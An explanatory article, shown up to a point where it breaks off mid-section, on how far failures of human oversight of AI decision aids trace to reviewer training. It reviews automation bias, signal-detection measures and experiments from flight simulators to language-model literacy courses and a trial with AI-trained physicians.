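# How much of AI oversight failure is operator training failure

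## What a human reviewer of AI does, and how a failure can be traced to training

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person reviews an AI system's output and can reject or change it. Hospitals, social media companies and armed forces all use AI systems this way. The software flags a scan, a post or a vehicle, and a reviewer, such as a clinician, a content moderator or a targeting officer, decides what to do about it. Governments rely on reviewers too. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents that require or advise human oversight of algorithms in the public sector.

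A human reviewer can miss an AI's mistake because of poor training, lack of time, or a screen that did not show the relevant fact. People often blame poor training and prescribe a course, which is sometimes right. The training share is the fraction of oversight failures that good training would have prevented.

### What the reviewer does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates oversight with the example of an emergency department radiologist who reads head scans with the help of an AI tool. The tool analyses each CT scan for acute haemorrhage, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist looks at the highlighted regions and the rest of the images, decides whether the patient is bleeding, and corrects the report if the tool was wrong. Reviewing a drug alert follows the same steps but takes much less time. A doctor orders a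 medicine, the prescribing software finds a possible interaction with something the patient already takes, and the doctor either cancels the order or dismisses the alert and goes ahead.

In content moderation, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) flags a post as probable hate speech and sends it to a queue. A moderator then checks the post against the company's rules and removes it or leaves it up. The right decision can depend on context that a classifier handles badly, such as whether the writer is using a slur or quoting one to condemn it.

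Military reviewers face higher stakes and often have less time. The United States uses the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other data to help identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than two thousand support staff. An officer using such a system sees a proposed identification, for instance that a vehicle under some trees is a rocket launcher. The officer checks it against the imagery and other intelligence, then passes it on or rejects it. With a smaller staff, fewer people are in a position to notice a wrong identification.

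All these reviewers go through the same steps. They notice that an output needs attention, check it against the evidence, judge whether it is right, and override it if it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same loop as monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. An error can get through at any step, and for different reasons. A radiologist might fail to check by never opening the images, or might study them but judge badly, mistaking a bleed for an artefact. A moderator might check properly and correctly judge that the classifier is wrong, but be unable to reverse its decision because the software offers no way to do so.

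Gaube and colleagues use the word oversight more widely than this, to include engineers who watch for a gradual decline in a system's accuracy and compliance officers who can order a hospital to have the system retrained. A reviewer's training matters mainly for what they call real-time oversight, where a person corrects or stops single outputs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective only if the person's involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. By that standard, signing every recommendation is not effective oversight unless the review changes some of them.

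### How a review goes wrong

The tools in these examples are decision aids, which raise alerts or recommend a decision but leave the decision to a person. Automation bias is relying on a decision aid instead of checking the evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the radiologist reports a bleed because the tool highlighted a harmless calcification. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when the radiologist misses an obvious bleed because the tool highlighted nothing.

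Complacency, which means checking an aid less than its reliability warrants, is closely related, but researchers measure it differently, by what the reviewer looks at. They might record which images a radiologist opened or how much of the patient's record they viewed. A reviewer can be complacent all year and make no mistakes if the aid is always right. When a reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, the outcome alone doesn't show whether they checked too little or checked carefully and misread the evidence. The remedy depends on which it was, because a reviewer who misreads the evidence needs more skill, while a complacent one needs a reason to check.

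Many experiments record only outcomes. Kahn and colleagues, who compared military cadets with civilians, counted following an aid's wrong advice as automation bias, rejecting its right advice as algorithm aversion, and the other two combinations as correct. They included only rounds in which participants could have verified the answer from the picture. Some honest misreadings of the picture will still be counted as automation bias.

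Algorithm aversion, or under-reliance, is the oversight failure of rejecting correct advice. It gets less attention than automation bias, perhaps because ignored correct recommendations rarely make the news. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode a risk-assessment tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which inflated detention rates. A reviewer who learns to distrust an aid can go from automation bias to algorithm aversion.

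Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a feeling, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. A course may leave a moderator thoroughly sceptical of the classifier, but the moderator may still accept its output if the queue is long enough.

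### Four things that go by the name of training

Saying that a reviewer lacked training can mean at least four different things, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

The newest is knowledge of AI. AI-literacy training teaches what AI systems can do, where they fail and how to assess their output. A clinician who has taken such a course knows that a language model can state an invented dosage confidently, but may still miss one at the end of a shift. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowing that models make things up, which is useful, from catching an invention in one's own work under time pressure. The paper also cites a systematic review that found 16 scales for measuring AI literacy, of which only 3 tested performance. Most of the others rely on self-report, so a high score may reflect little more than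 confidence.

Reviewers also need skill in the task itself. A radiologist learns to recognise a bleed over years of residency, mostly without AI. A moderator learns the company's rules and the local slang, and a targeting officer learns to tell one vehicle from another in a grainy picture. This skill matters at the judging step, because a reviewer who could not have reached the right answer alone has little basis for rejecting a wrong one from the machine.

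In error-exposure training, trainers deliberately make the aid fail so that trainees experience its errors rather than only hearing about them in a lecture. Trainees follow a bad recommendation, find out that it was bad, and, in theory, check more carefully afterwards.

Job experience is often mistaken for training, but a veteran who reads scans better than a newcomer may still be worse at checking the AI. Someone who has used a good aid for three years has seen it be right thousands of times but may never have learned when it was wrong. Experience builds skill only when people find out how their decisions turned out, and many reviewers do not. Gaube and colleagues warn that missing feedback, reduced practice and the habit of leaving the thinking to the machine can erode the expertise that oversight needs.

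Someone can be trained in one of these four senses but not in another, for example a senior consultant who has taken no AI course, or a new graduate with a certificate in AI. If an inquiry reports that "staff lacked training", readers learn very little unless someone specifies which kind.

### Can training fix automation bias?

Kahn and colleagues write that automation bias is "primarily a human factors and training issue". The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, developed by the United States and released in February 2023, reflects a similar view. Under Provision G, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding. According to the Lieber Institute's article of the same title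 (2023), 32 states had endorsed it as of 1 November 2023. Nearly 60 had done so by October 2024. Some duties to train reviewers are legally binding, including the EU's.

Kahn and colleagues give rather thin reasoning for their phrase. They cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, and they infer that the problem is on the human side. They may be right, but "human factors" is the name of a discipline that studies how workload, equipment and layout shape what people do, so the phrase covers much besides training. The finding about accuracy doesn't single out training either, because even a well-trained person has less reason to check an aid that is nearly always right.

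By contrast, an older review of the experimental literature, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias occurs in novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey say appears when people have several tasks to do at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. If that is the mechanism, instruction would be of limited help, because telling a busy nurse to watch the monitor more closely does not give the nurse any more attention.

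Training could still reduce automation bias even if it cannot prevent it. If a course removed a third of commission errors, Parasuraman and Manzey would still be right that training had not prevented them. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reached a milder but compatible conclusion a year later in *Automation bias*. They screened 13,821 papers, kept 74, and listed training among the measures that may mitigate automation bias, along with making users accountable and changing the design of the aid. They also listed workload, task complexity and time pressure among the conditions that influence it.

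Green objects more fundamentally that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making a prediction unaided. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is a more difficult job than the one the software took over. Training may ease some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it. Worse, in Green's view, rules that require a human reviewer shift the blame for bad systems onto people with little power over them. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man based on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and disciplined the officers involved, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

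This view has some merit, but the argument about difficulty proves less than it seems to. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall can still be useful by correcting a fair number of its errors while leaving most of its correct outputs alone. A family doctor who remembers an allergy missing from the record can correct software that is more accurate than the doctor on average. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Green treats the limit on what better oversight could achieve as an open empirical question.

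The two camps differ more in tone than in substance. They disagree about how large an effect training has, but hardly anyone thinks it has none, and it would be odd to think that training is the only factor.

### The training share

Suppose that untrained and trained reviewers face the same cases under the same conditions. Then

training share = (failure rate untrained − failure rate trained) / failure rate untrained

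If untrained reviewers miss 60 percent of an aid's errors and trained reviewers miss 40 percent, training would have prevented 20 of every 60 misses in the untrained group. The training share is therefore 33 percent. Epidemiologists use the same fraction to calculate the proportion of smokers' lung cancers due to smoking.

The figure of 33 percent assumes that nobody in the workforce has had the training, but real workforces are mixed. If half the reviewers are untrained and miss 60 percent of errors, and the other half are trained and miss 40 percent, the average miss rate is 50 percent. Training the untrained half would lower it to 40 percent, removing 20 percent of the misses. If only one reviewer in ten is untrained, training that person removes less than 5 percent. Training has the same effect on an individual in all these workforces, but the share of misses it removes depends on how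 many reviewers are still untrained. A hospital whose staff have all taken the course has a training share of zero with respect to that course, however many errors they miss, though it might still gain from a better course.

A high training share does not mean a large benefit. Training that cuts a miss rate from 3 percent to 1 percent has a training share of 67 percent, twice that of a course that cuts the rate from 60 percent to 40 percent, but it prevents only a tenth as many misses.

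Unless reviewers are randomly assigned to training, a difference between trained and untrained reviewers may reflect something other than the training. Reviewers who volunteer for a course may be more careful to begin with, and a hospital that pays for training may also pay for enough staff. Even a randomized comparison measures only the net effect. If training prevented 25 misses but caused 5 new ones, for example by drawing attention to the wrong part of the image, the formula would give 20.

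For the same reason, the share cannot settle an individual case. When training lowers the miss rate from 60 percent to 40, nobody can tell which misses it would have prevented. In an inquiry into a single death, the chance that training would have prevented the miss is about one in three, if training never causes misses and the case was typical. But inquiries usually study cases because they were not typical.

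Reviewers' failures are hard to find because an error that a reviewer misses goes unreported, and in ordinary work it may never be discovered. Researchers therefore use seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real or realistic cases, so that they can count exactly how many the reviewer misses. But frequent seeded errors can make reviewers more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work. A reviewer in a study might see a mistake in every third case, while reviewers of a real system might go weeks without seeing one.

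### Catching more errors by objecting more often

Reviewers can fail by overriding correct outputs as well as by missing wrong ones. In an invented example, an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer looks at every output, and whenever the reviewer overrides a wrong one, the replacement is right.

| Per 1,000 cases | Untrained reviewers | Trained reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 40 | 60 |
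| AI errors missed | 60 | 40 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 20 | 50 |
| Total errors after review | 80 | 90 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.76 | 1.85 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.13 | 0.67 |

The training share of misses is again 33 percent, but total errors rise from 80 to 90, so a report that gave only the training share would make the course look like a success. With no review there would have been 100 errors, so the untrained reviewers removed a net 20 and the trained ones only 10. The training share, calculated from total errors instead of misses, is minus 12.5 percent.

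Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise, explains what happened. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and Peh and colleagues use it to score people on checking tasks. In this theory, each output looks wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong outputs usually look worse than correct ones, but some correct outputs look worse than some wrong ones. The reviewer sets a threshold and objects to any output that looks worse than that.

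Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impression a wrong output makes and the average impression a correct one makes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the standard definition, which measures this distance in standard deviations of the impressions. A reviewer with a d′ of zero cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold. When the task is to detect AI errors, a reviewer with a high c needs strong evidence of an error before objecting.

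Both follow from the two columns of the table. Let H be the proportion of AI errors that the reviewer catches and F the proportion of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and let z convert a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the untrained group, H is 40/100 and F is 20/900, so d′ = −0.25 + 2.01 = 1.76. For the trained group, H is 60/100 and F is 50/900, so d′ = 0.25 + 1.59 = 1.85 after rounding. Sensitivity is nearly the same in both groups, but the criterion drops from 1.13 to 0.67, so the trained reviewers are mainly readier to object. They object to 20 more wrong outputs and 30 more correct ones. The second increase is larger because there are nine times as many correct outputs.

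Only 3 or 4 of the 20 extra errors the trained reviewers caught are due to better judgement, and the rest are due to objecting more often. At their sensitivity (d′) of 1.85, they would have caught 43 or 44 errors if they had kept their wrong overrides to the earlier 20. A course that improved reviewers' ability to tell good outputs from bad, so that they caught 60 errors with the same 20 wrong overrides, would have raised d′ to about 2.26 and cut total errors to 60.

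The lower threshold can still be the better choice. The trained group made 20 fewer misses and 30 more wrong overrides, so it did less harm overall if a miss is more than one and a half times as harmful as a wrong override. A missed brain haemorrhage surely is, if a wrong override only leads to a second look by a colleague. The answer is less obvious for a content moderator, whose misses leave nasty posts up and whose wrong overrides take harmless ones down.

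The trade-off also depends on how accurate the AI is. With these two groups of reviewers, training lowers the total number of errors only if the system is wrong in more than one case in seven. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a general model of advice-taking to reach a similar conclusion, that readiness to accept the AI's advice improves the joint result when the AI is more accurate than the person but can do harm when the person is more accurate. As AI systems improve, a course that mainly makes people suspicious will lead them to reject more good advice.

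A single accuracy score can hide the difference between a group of reviewers that accepts too many AI outputs and one that rejects too many, because both can make the same total number of mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) addresses this problem. An experiment on training therefore needs to measure both how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they override. With only the first figure, nobody can tell whether a course taught reviewers to recognize errors or just to reject more outputs.

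The model assumes that the reviewer examined every case. Someone who examines four cases in ten with perfect judgement and approves the rest without looking will also catch about 40 errors in 100, but changing that person's sensitivity or threshold would not fix the problem. Measures of complacency matter because only a record of what the reviewer opened and read can distinguish this person from one who examines every case and misses the errors.

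### When training is one cause among several

Suppose that training would have prevented 20 of the 60 misses in the example, and that doubling the time per case would have prevented 50. The training share is then 33 percent and the time share is 83 percent. They add up to 117 percent because at least 10 of the misses would have been prevented by either remedy and are counted in both shares. For example, a trained radiologist might see a faint bleed at once, while an untrained one might see it after another minute. Such a miss happens only when the reader is both untrained and hurried, so removing either condition would prevent it.

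The same failure can have several causes, so their shares can add up to more than 100 percent. If training contributes to 33 percent of failures, other causes can still contribute to more than 67 percent. A finding that time pressure accounts for most misses therefore does not refute a finding that training accounts for many of them.

The opposite can also happen, when neither training nor extra time works alone. A moderator who has five seconds per post and does not know the signs of a coded threat may still miss one after a course, because there is no time to apply the training. With more time but no course, the moderator may read the whole post without recognizing the signs. Each remedy alone has a share of zero, even though the two together might solve the problem. A share measured in a quiet laboratory can therefore be too high for a crowded emergency department, and a disappointing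 result from a crowded department does not prove that the course was useless.

Some failures have causes other than training. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective reviewer needs four things: the causal power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and fitting intentions. Even the best-trained reviewer will fail if the stop button does not work, or if the job is so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind on it. Sterz and colleagues count that inattention as a lack of self-control in their sense, though most managers would call it carelessness.

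Gaube and colleagues break the job into finer conditions: the relevant information has to be available, the reviewer has to detect it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and a workable intervention has to exist. Training can improve detection, interpretation and part of the ability to act. It cannot put a missing kidney test on the prescriber's screen, give a junior analyst the authority to halt a strike, or give more time to a moderator whose employer rewards speed. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise separate a lack of time to evaluate an output from a lack of education about where systems go wrong, and note that a lack of time can lead skilled professionals to make mistakes.

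It is not always clear whether a failure comes from the reviewer's training or from the conditions of the job. A well-trained prescriber may notice that the kidney test is missing and ring the laboratory, and a well-trained analyst may know whom to call when the software offers no way to object. Formal authority can be worthless if everyone who uses it is reprimanded. The fair test is to imagine a colleague with excellent training in the same position, with the same screen, time and permissions. If that colleague would also have let the error through, lack of training did not cause the failure, even if an inquiry recommends more training.

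## Laboratory experiments that trained people to catch a decision aid's errors

In a laboratory, experimenters can give trained and untrained people the same screen, time limit and seeded errors, so any difference in what they miss comes from the training or from chance. Only a handful of experiments have varied training this way. The older ones used simulated aircraft and spacecraft with conventional automation, and the newer ones used language models. The training share in these experiments ranges from roughly zero to almost 80 percent, depending on how the experimenters taught people and which errors they counted.

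### Telling people about automation bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights on a computer, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The pilot used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention. The pilot also watched several gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. An automated aid announced these events and displayed the right response. Six times it failed to announce an event, and six times it gave a wrong instruction, for example by announcing that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not.

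The experimenters told every student that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and the map were always right, so anyone who looked at the relevant gauge could catch a wrong instruction. They told some crews that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and others that they had to. They told a third set of crews that they had to check, and also taught them about people's tendency to rely too much on such aids, and about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

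Crews told only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those taught about automation bias followed 2.59. The training share is (3.84 − 2.59) / 3.84, or 33 percent, which is a good result for a longer briefing, but these crews still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. Crews ordered to verify followed 3.31, which is not significantly different from 3.84. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and none of the briefings changed that number significantly.

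The evidence for the 33 percent is weaker than the report suggests. Skitka gives an F of 12.80 for the effect of training, where F compares the differences between groups with the spread within them. But the published means and standard deviations, with 32 crews per group, give an F of only about 3.8. With the lower F, the gap between 3.84 and 2.59 is still statistically significant, but the gap between the lesson and the bare order to verify is not. The experiment therefore supports teaching people about automation bias over telling them that they may check, but it is much less clear whether the lesson works better than an order.

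Skitka also does not report how often the trained crews ignored correct instructions, so some of the improvement could have come from crews rejecting more instructions regardless of whether they were correct. That is less likely here than in most oversight, because crews could tell whether an instruction was correct by glancing at the gauge.

The same experiment tested two remedies other than training, and neither reduced either type of error. One was adding a second crew member. Pairs made as many errors as students working alone, although the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and so was not a dedicated checker. The other was a prompt: for half of the crews, the aid displayed the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

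Pilots notice the two kinds of error differently, which may explain why a lesson covering both reduced only one. A wrong instruction appears on the screen and prompts the pilot to check the gauge. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears, so the pilot can catch it only by scanning the gauges while steering, and a lesson does not free any attention for that. Lack of skill was probably not the problem. In another experiment in the same report, with 80 students, those who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, while those who flew without it missed 0.18 of the same events.

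According to the abstract of a 1998 paper on related studies with students and pilots, the training reduced omission errors. But the NASA report and *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the student experiment, both report that it reduced commission errors. Someone may have swapped the two terms in the 1998 abstract, or the pilots may have responded differently from the students. For the student experiment, the NASA report is the better guide because it gives the means.

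### Letting people see the aid fail

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tried error-exposure training instead. Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft cabin, which normally kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within limits by itself. Occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke, and a decision aid raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and advised how to deal with the fault. Participants could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. The computer logged every click, so the researchers could measure complacency directly.

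In an early experiment with 24 participants, some encountered false diagnoses during practice, while the rest were only told that the aid might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) reports that the first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but looked at the system no more often than the others while the aid was silent. The experiment provides little evidence about actual errors. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 21 percent of the participants in this early experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. That is about five people, too few to estimate meaningfully what share of the errors was due to training.

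In 2008 Bahner and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, in which the aid missed faults during practice. They taught 24 engineering students to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they introduced the aid, warning everyone that it could fail and that they should cross-check. For half of the students, the aid then gave no alarm for two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they knew. For the other half, it caught all ten. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, and 14 faults occurred. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

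At the tenth fault, the first missed alarm, 80 percent of the students who had only heard the warning made an omission error, against 18.2 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms in practice. The training share is (80 − 18.2) / 80, or 77 percent. At the thirteenth fault, the second missed alarm, the figures were 22.2 percent and 18.2 percent, for a training share of 18 percent. These percentages correspond to 8 of 10 students against 2 of 11 at the tenth fault, and 2 of 9 against 2 of 11 at the thirteenth. A few of the students who had only heard the warning are missing from these counts. With only two errors in each group at the thirteenth fault, the 18 percent share could just as well be zero.

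The other students had caught up because the missed alarm at the tenth fault taught them on the job what the trained students had learned in practice. The trained students had not got worse. Such training teaches the lesson one error earlier, so its value depends on how many errors a reviewer will meet. If both groups had gone on missing 18.2 percent after the first missed alarm, the training share would have been 25 percent over ten missed alarms and 3 percent over a hundred.

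That calculation understates the value of the training in two situations. In a hospital, the first error may kill someone. And many reviewers don't find out about their errors, so they can't learn from them and catch up with people who had the training.

The click logs support part of this explanation. While the aid was silent, the trained students looked up about 19 pieces of information a minute and the others about 14. But the students who caught the first missed alarm had not checked significantly more than the students who missed it. The groups were small, and it remains unproven that more checking led to fewer errors.

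The false diagnosis at the end fooled 74 percent of the students, with about equal numbers in both groups, so the training share for commission errors was roughly zero. All of the students had just worked through two missed alarms, which gave them good reason to doubt the aid when it was silent, but most still accepted its diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge each function of an aid separately, so training should include failures of every function. That is easy enough for an aid with two functions, but it would be much harder for a language model that summarises a patient's record, calculates a dose and drafts a letter in one reply.

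### One false diagnosis and the next

Manzey and colleagues used the same simulated cabin with 88 engineering students to test whether encountering a false diagnosis protects people against the next one, which the missed-alarm experiment did not test. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey explain in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment, that only students who had passed a 45-minute test of handling faults by hand could take part, and that all of them were warned to cross-check every diagnosis. The aid then gave half of the students a false diagnosis at the very start of their work with it. After either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a false one.

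Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail, 9 followed the false diagnosis (20.4 percent), compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail (4.5 percent). The training share is therefore 78 percent. This is the best result for training against commission errors in these experiments, though it rests on a difference of seven people. Skill and a warning together were not enough to prevent the 9 errors, since everyone had passed the skills test and heard the warning.

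Two years earlier, Manzey had co-written *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review that was very sceptical of training. Manzey and colleagues now suggested that experiencing failures directly may be an effective countermeasure.

Students who had met the early failure regained trust in the aid as it gave correct diagnoses, but they did not check it less. Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the trust lost to one false one. Over two hours in which the aid made almost no errors, these students looked up 97.4 percent of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0 percent for the others.

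After 5 correct diagnoses, none of the 22 students who had experienced an early failure of the aid followed the false diagnosis, compared with 6 of the 22 who had not. After 20 correct diagnoses, the counts were 2 and 3, respectively. The training share therefore fell from 100 percent to 33 percent, but with so few errors, the drop could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also stopped the simulation right after each student's final decision and asked what the student had looked at. Of the 11 who followed the false diagnosis, 6 had not looked up everything they needed. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when the display had shown a much lower one. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It may help explain why Skitka's order to verify had so little effect, since a person can obey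 it by glancing at the gauge without taking in the reading.

| Experiment | Training | Error | Without training | With training | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Order to verify | Commission | 3.84 of 6 | 3.31 of 6 | 14% (not significant) |
| Skitka | Lesson on automation bias | Commission | 3.84 of 6 | 2.59 of 6 | 33% |
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed alarms in practice | Omission, first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% | 77% |
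| Bahner and colleagues | Missed alarms in practice | Omission, second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% | 18% (two errors in each group) |
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed alarms in practice | Commission | About 74% | About 74% | About 0% |
| Manzey and colleagues | One false diagnosis | Commission | 20.4% | 4.5% | 78% |

The two highest shares come from people who had already seen the aid fail in the same way. But Skitka's lesson prevented more errors than Manzey and colleagues' false diagnosis did, about 21 per 100 wrong instructions compared with 16.

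### Lessons about language models

People show automation bias with AI tools as well as with older automation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites evidence from medical diagnosis and other fields. The training results may not carry over to AI tools as easily, because Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer often has nothing comparable to check it against.

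Most of the newer experiments have tried AI-literacy training. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high school seniors to a control group or to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use. The students then solved mathematical puzzles using ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1 percent of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce that rate. Puppart and Aru also found that the text may have made students more likely to reject correct recommendations.

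A longer lesson did better in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of 116 students aged 13 to 15. One group attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with guidance on writing prompts and evaluating responses. Two days later, both groups worked on six science tasks with an AI system. The workshop students rephrased their questions and asked follow-up questions more often, and judged more accurately whether a response was correct.

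Several differences could explain why the workshop helped and the text did not. The workshop taught students what to do as well as what to know. The science students could also use what they had learned by asking the system more questions, whereas students given a finished recommendation for a puzzle mainly had to solve the puzzle. The two studies also measured different outcomes. Asking more follow-up questions is a sign of better checking, but students who do so may still accept just as many wrong answers.

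Another approach is to teach people where a particular model tends to fail. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried this with a language model answering multiple-choice questions, but the people they taught did not answer more accurately with the model's help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) suspected that the choice of accuracy as the measure partly explained this result. Someone may know that the model is bad at logic puzzles but be unable to solve the puzzle without it. They therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again.

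Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large. But no control group saw the questions twice without the lesson, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Predicting failures is also only part of a reviewer's job, because someone who knows where a model tends to fail still has to find the error.

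The lesson also made people worse at predicting failures on some subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, the accuracy of Stringham and colleagues' participants dropped from 64 percent to 12 percent, apparently because they applied verbal descriptions of the model's weaknesses to questions that did not fit them. The Berlin students had instead applied what they learned too narrowly, only to the one function they had seen fail.

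Such a lesson can also cover only some of a model's errors. Stringham and colleagues tested models on 4,900 school mathematics problems and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which together accounted for 37.6 percent of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o they found one, which accounted for 11.2 percent. If reviewers miss all kinds of error equally often, even a perfect lesson on that one weakness could prevent only about 11 percent of their misses. Reviewers who then rejected every answer involving that skill might reject as many as two correct answers for each wrong one.

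Both models are now long out of date. Across the five models that Stringham and colleagues tested on these problems, the number of teachable weaknesses ranged from one to seven and was not related in any simple way to how capable the model was. A hospital that taught its staff one model's weaknesses would have to find and teach the new model's weaknesses after each upgrade. The automatic method that Mozannar and colleagues used to find weaknesses recovered the known ones only moderately well, so some of what their participants learned may have been wrong.

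A general warning does not go out of date, but there is little evidence that it helps much by itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told all their participants that the AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In one of their experiments, participants read the system's long answers to questions and then searched online to verify them. Even after the warning and the search, they became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Because everyone received the warning, the experiment cannot show whether it helped a little.

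### From the laboratory to the job

Laboratory conditions both raise and lower the estimated share of oversight failure due to training. Errors were frequent in these experiments. The Berlin aid failed on 3 of 14 faults in the missed-alarm experiment, and half of the puzzle recommendations were wrong. Untrained participants soon saw an error and could learn from it, which shrinks the measured benefit of training. A reviewer who sees an error only every few weeks has fewer chances to learn this way, so early exposure to errors might help more on the job than it did in Berlin.

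Checking was also unusually easy, which probably made training look more effective. In the Berlin simulation, people could verify most diagnoses with two to four clicks, and the readings left no doubt about whether the aid was right. Reviewers often have to work much harder for a less certain answer. In a randomized experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's suggestions, and they let more wrong suggestions stand when correcting them took extra effort. So even if a course gets people to make a few clicks, they may still skip a check that takes ten minutes.

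Most participants were students, taking part for pay or course credit, and nobody came to harm when they missed an error. Professionals know their task better and face more serious consequences for mistakes, but they also have habits formed over years of using an aid that was nearly always right. It is hard to guess which matters more.

The biggest difference between these experiments and the job is time. Manzey and colleagues point out that automation bias usually develops over months and years, while experimenters have to imitate the process within a couple of hours. Their finding that checking held up through 20 correct diagnoses is encouraging, but a prescriber may go through 20 alerts in a morning. The longest gap between lesson and test reported in these experiments is two days, in the school workshop, while a hospital that trains its staff yearly needs the effect to last a year.

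## Randomized trials with physicians trained in AI

Physicians have the professional skill that most of the students in these experiments lacked, and some have now taken long courses on AI. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) tested whether such physicians still follow a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports their trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training.

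### Wrong advice after 20 hours of training

The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. It had to include hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation, according to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could consult ordinary medical references and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 of the physicians and in none for the other 22. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and the researchers intended a trained doctor to be able to identify them.

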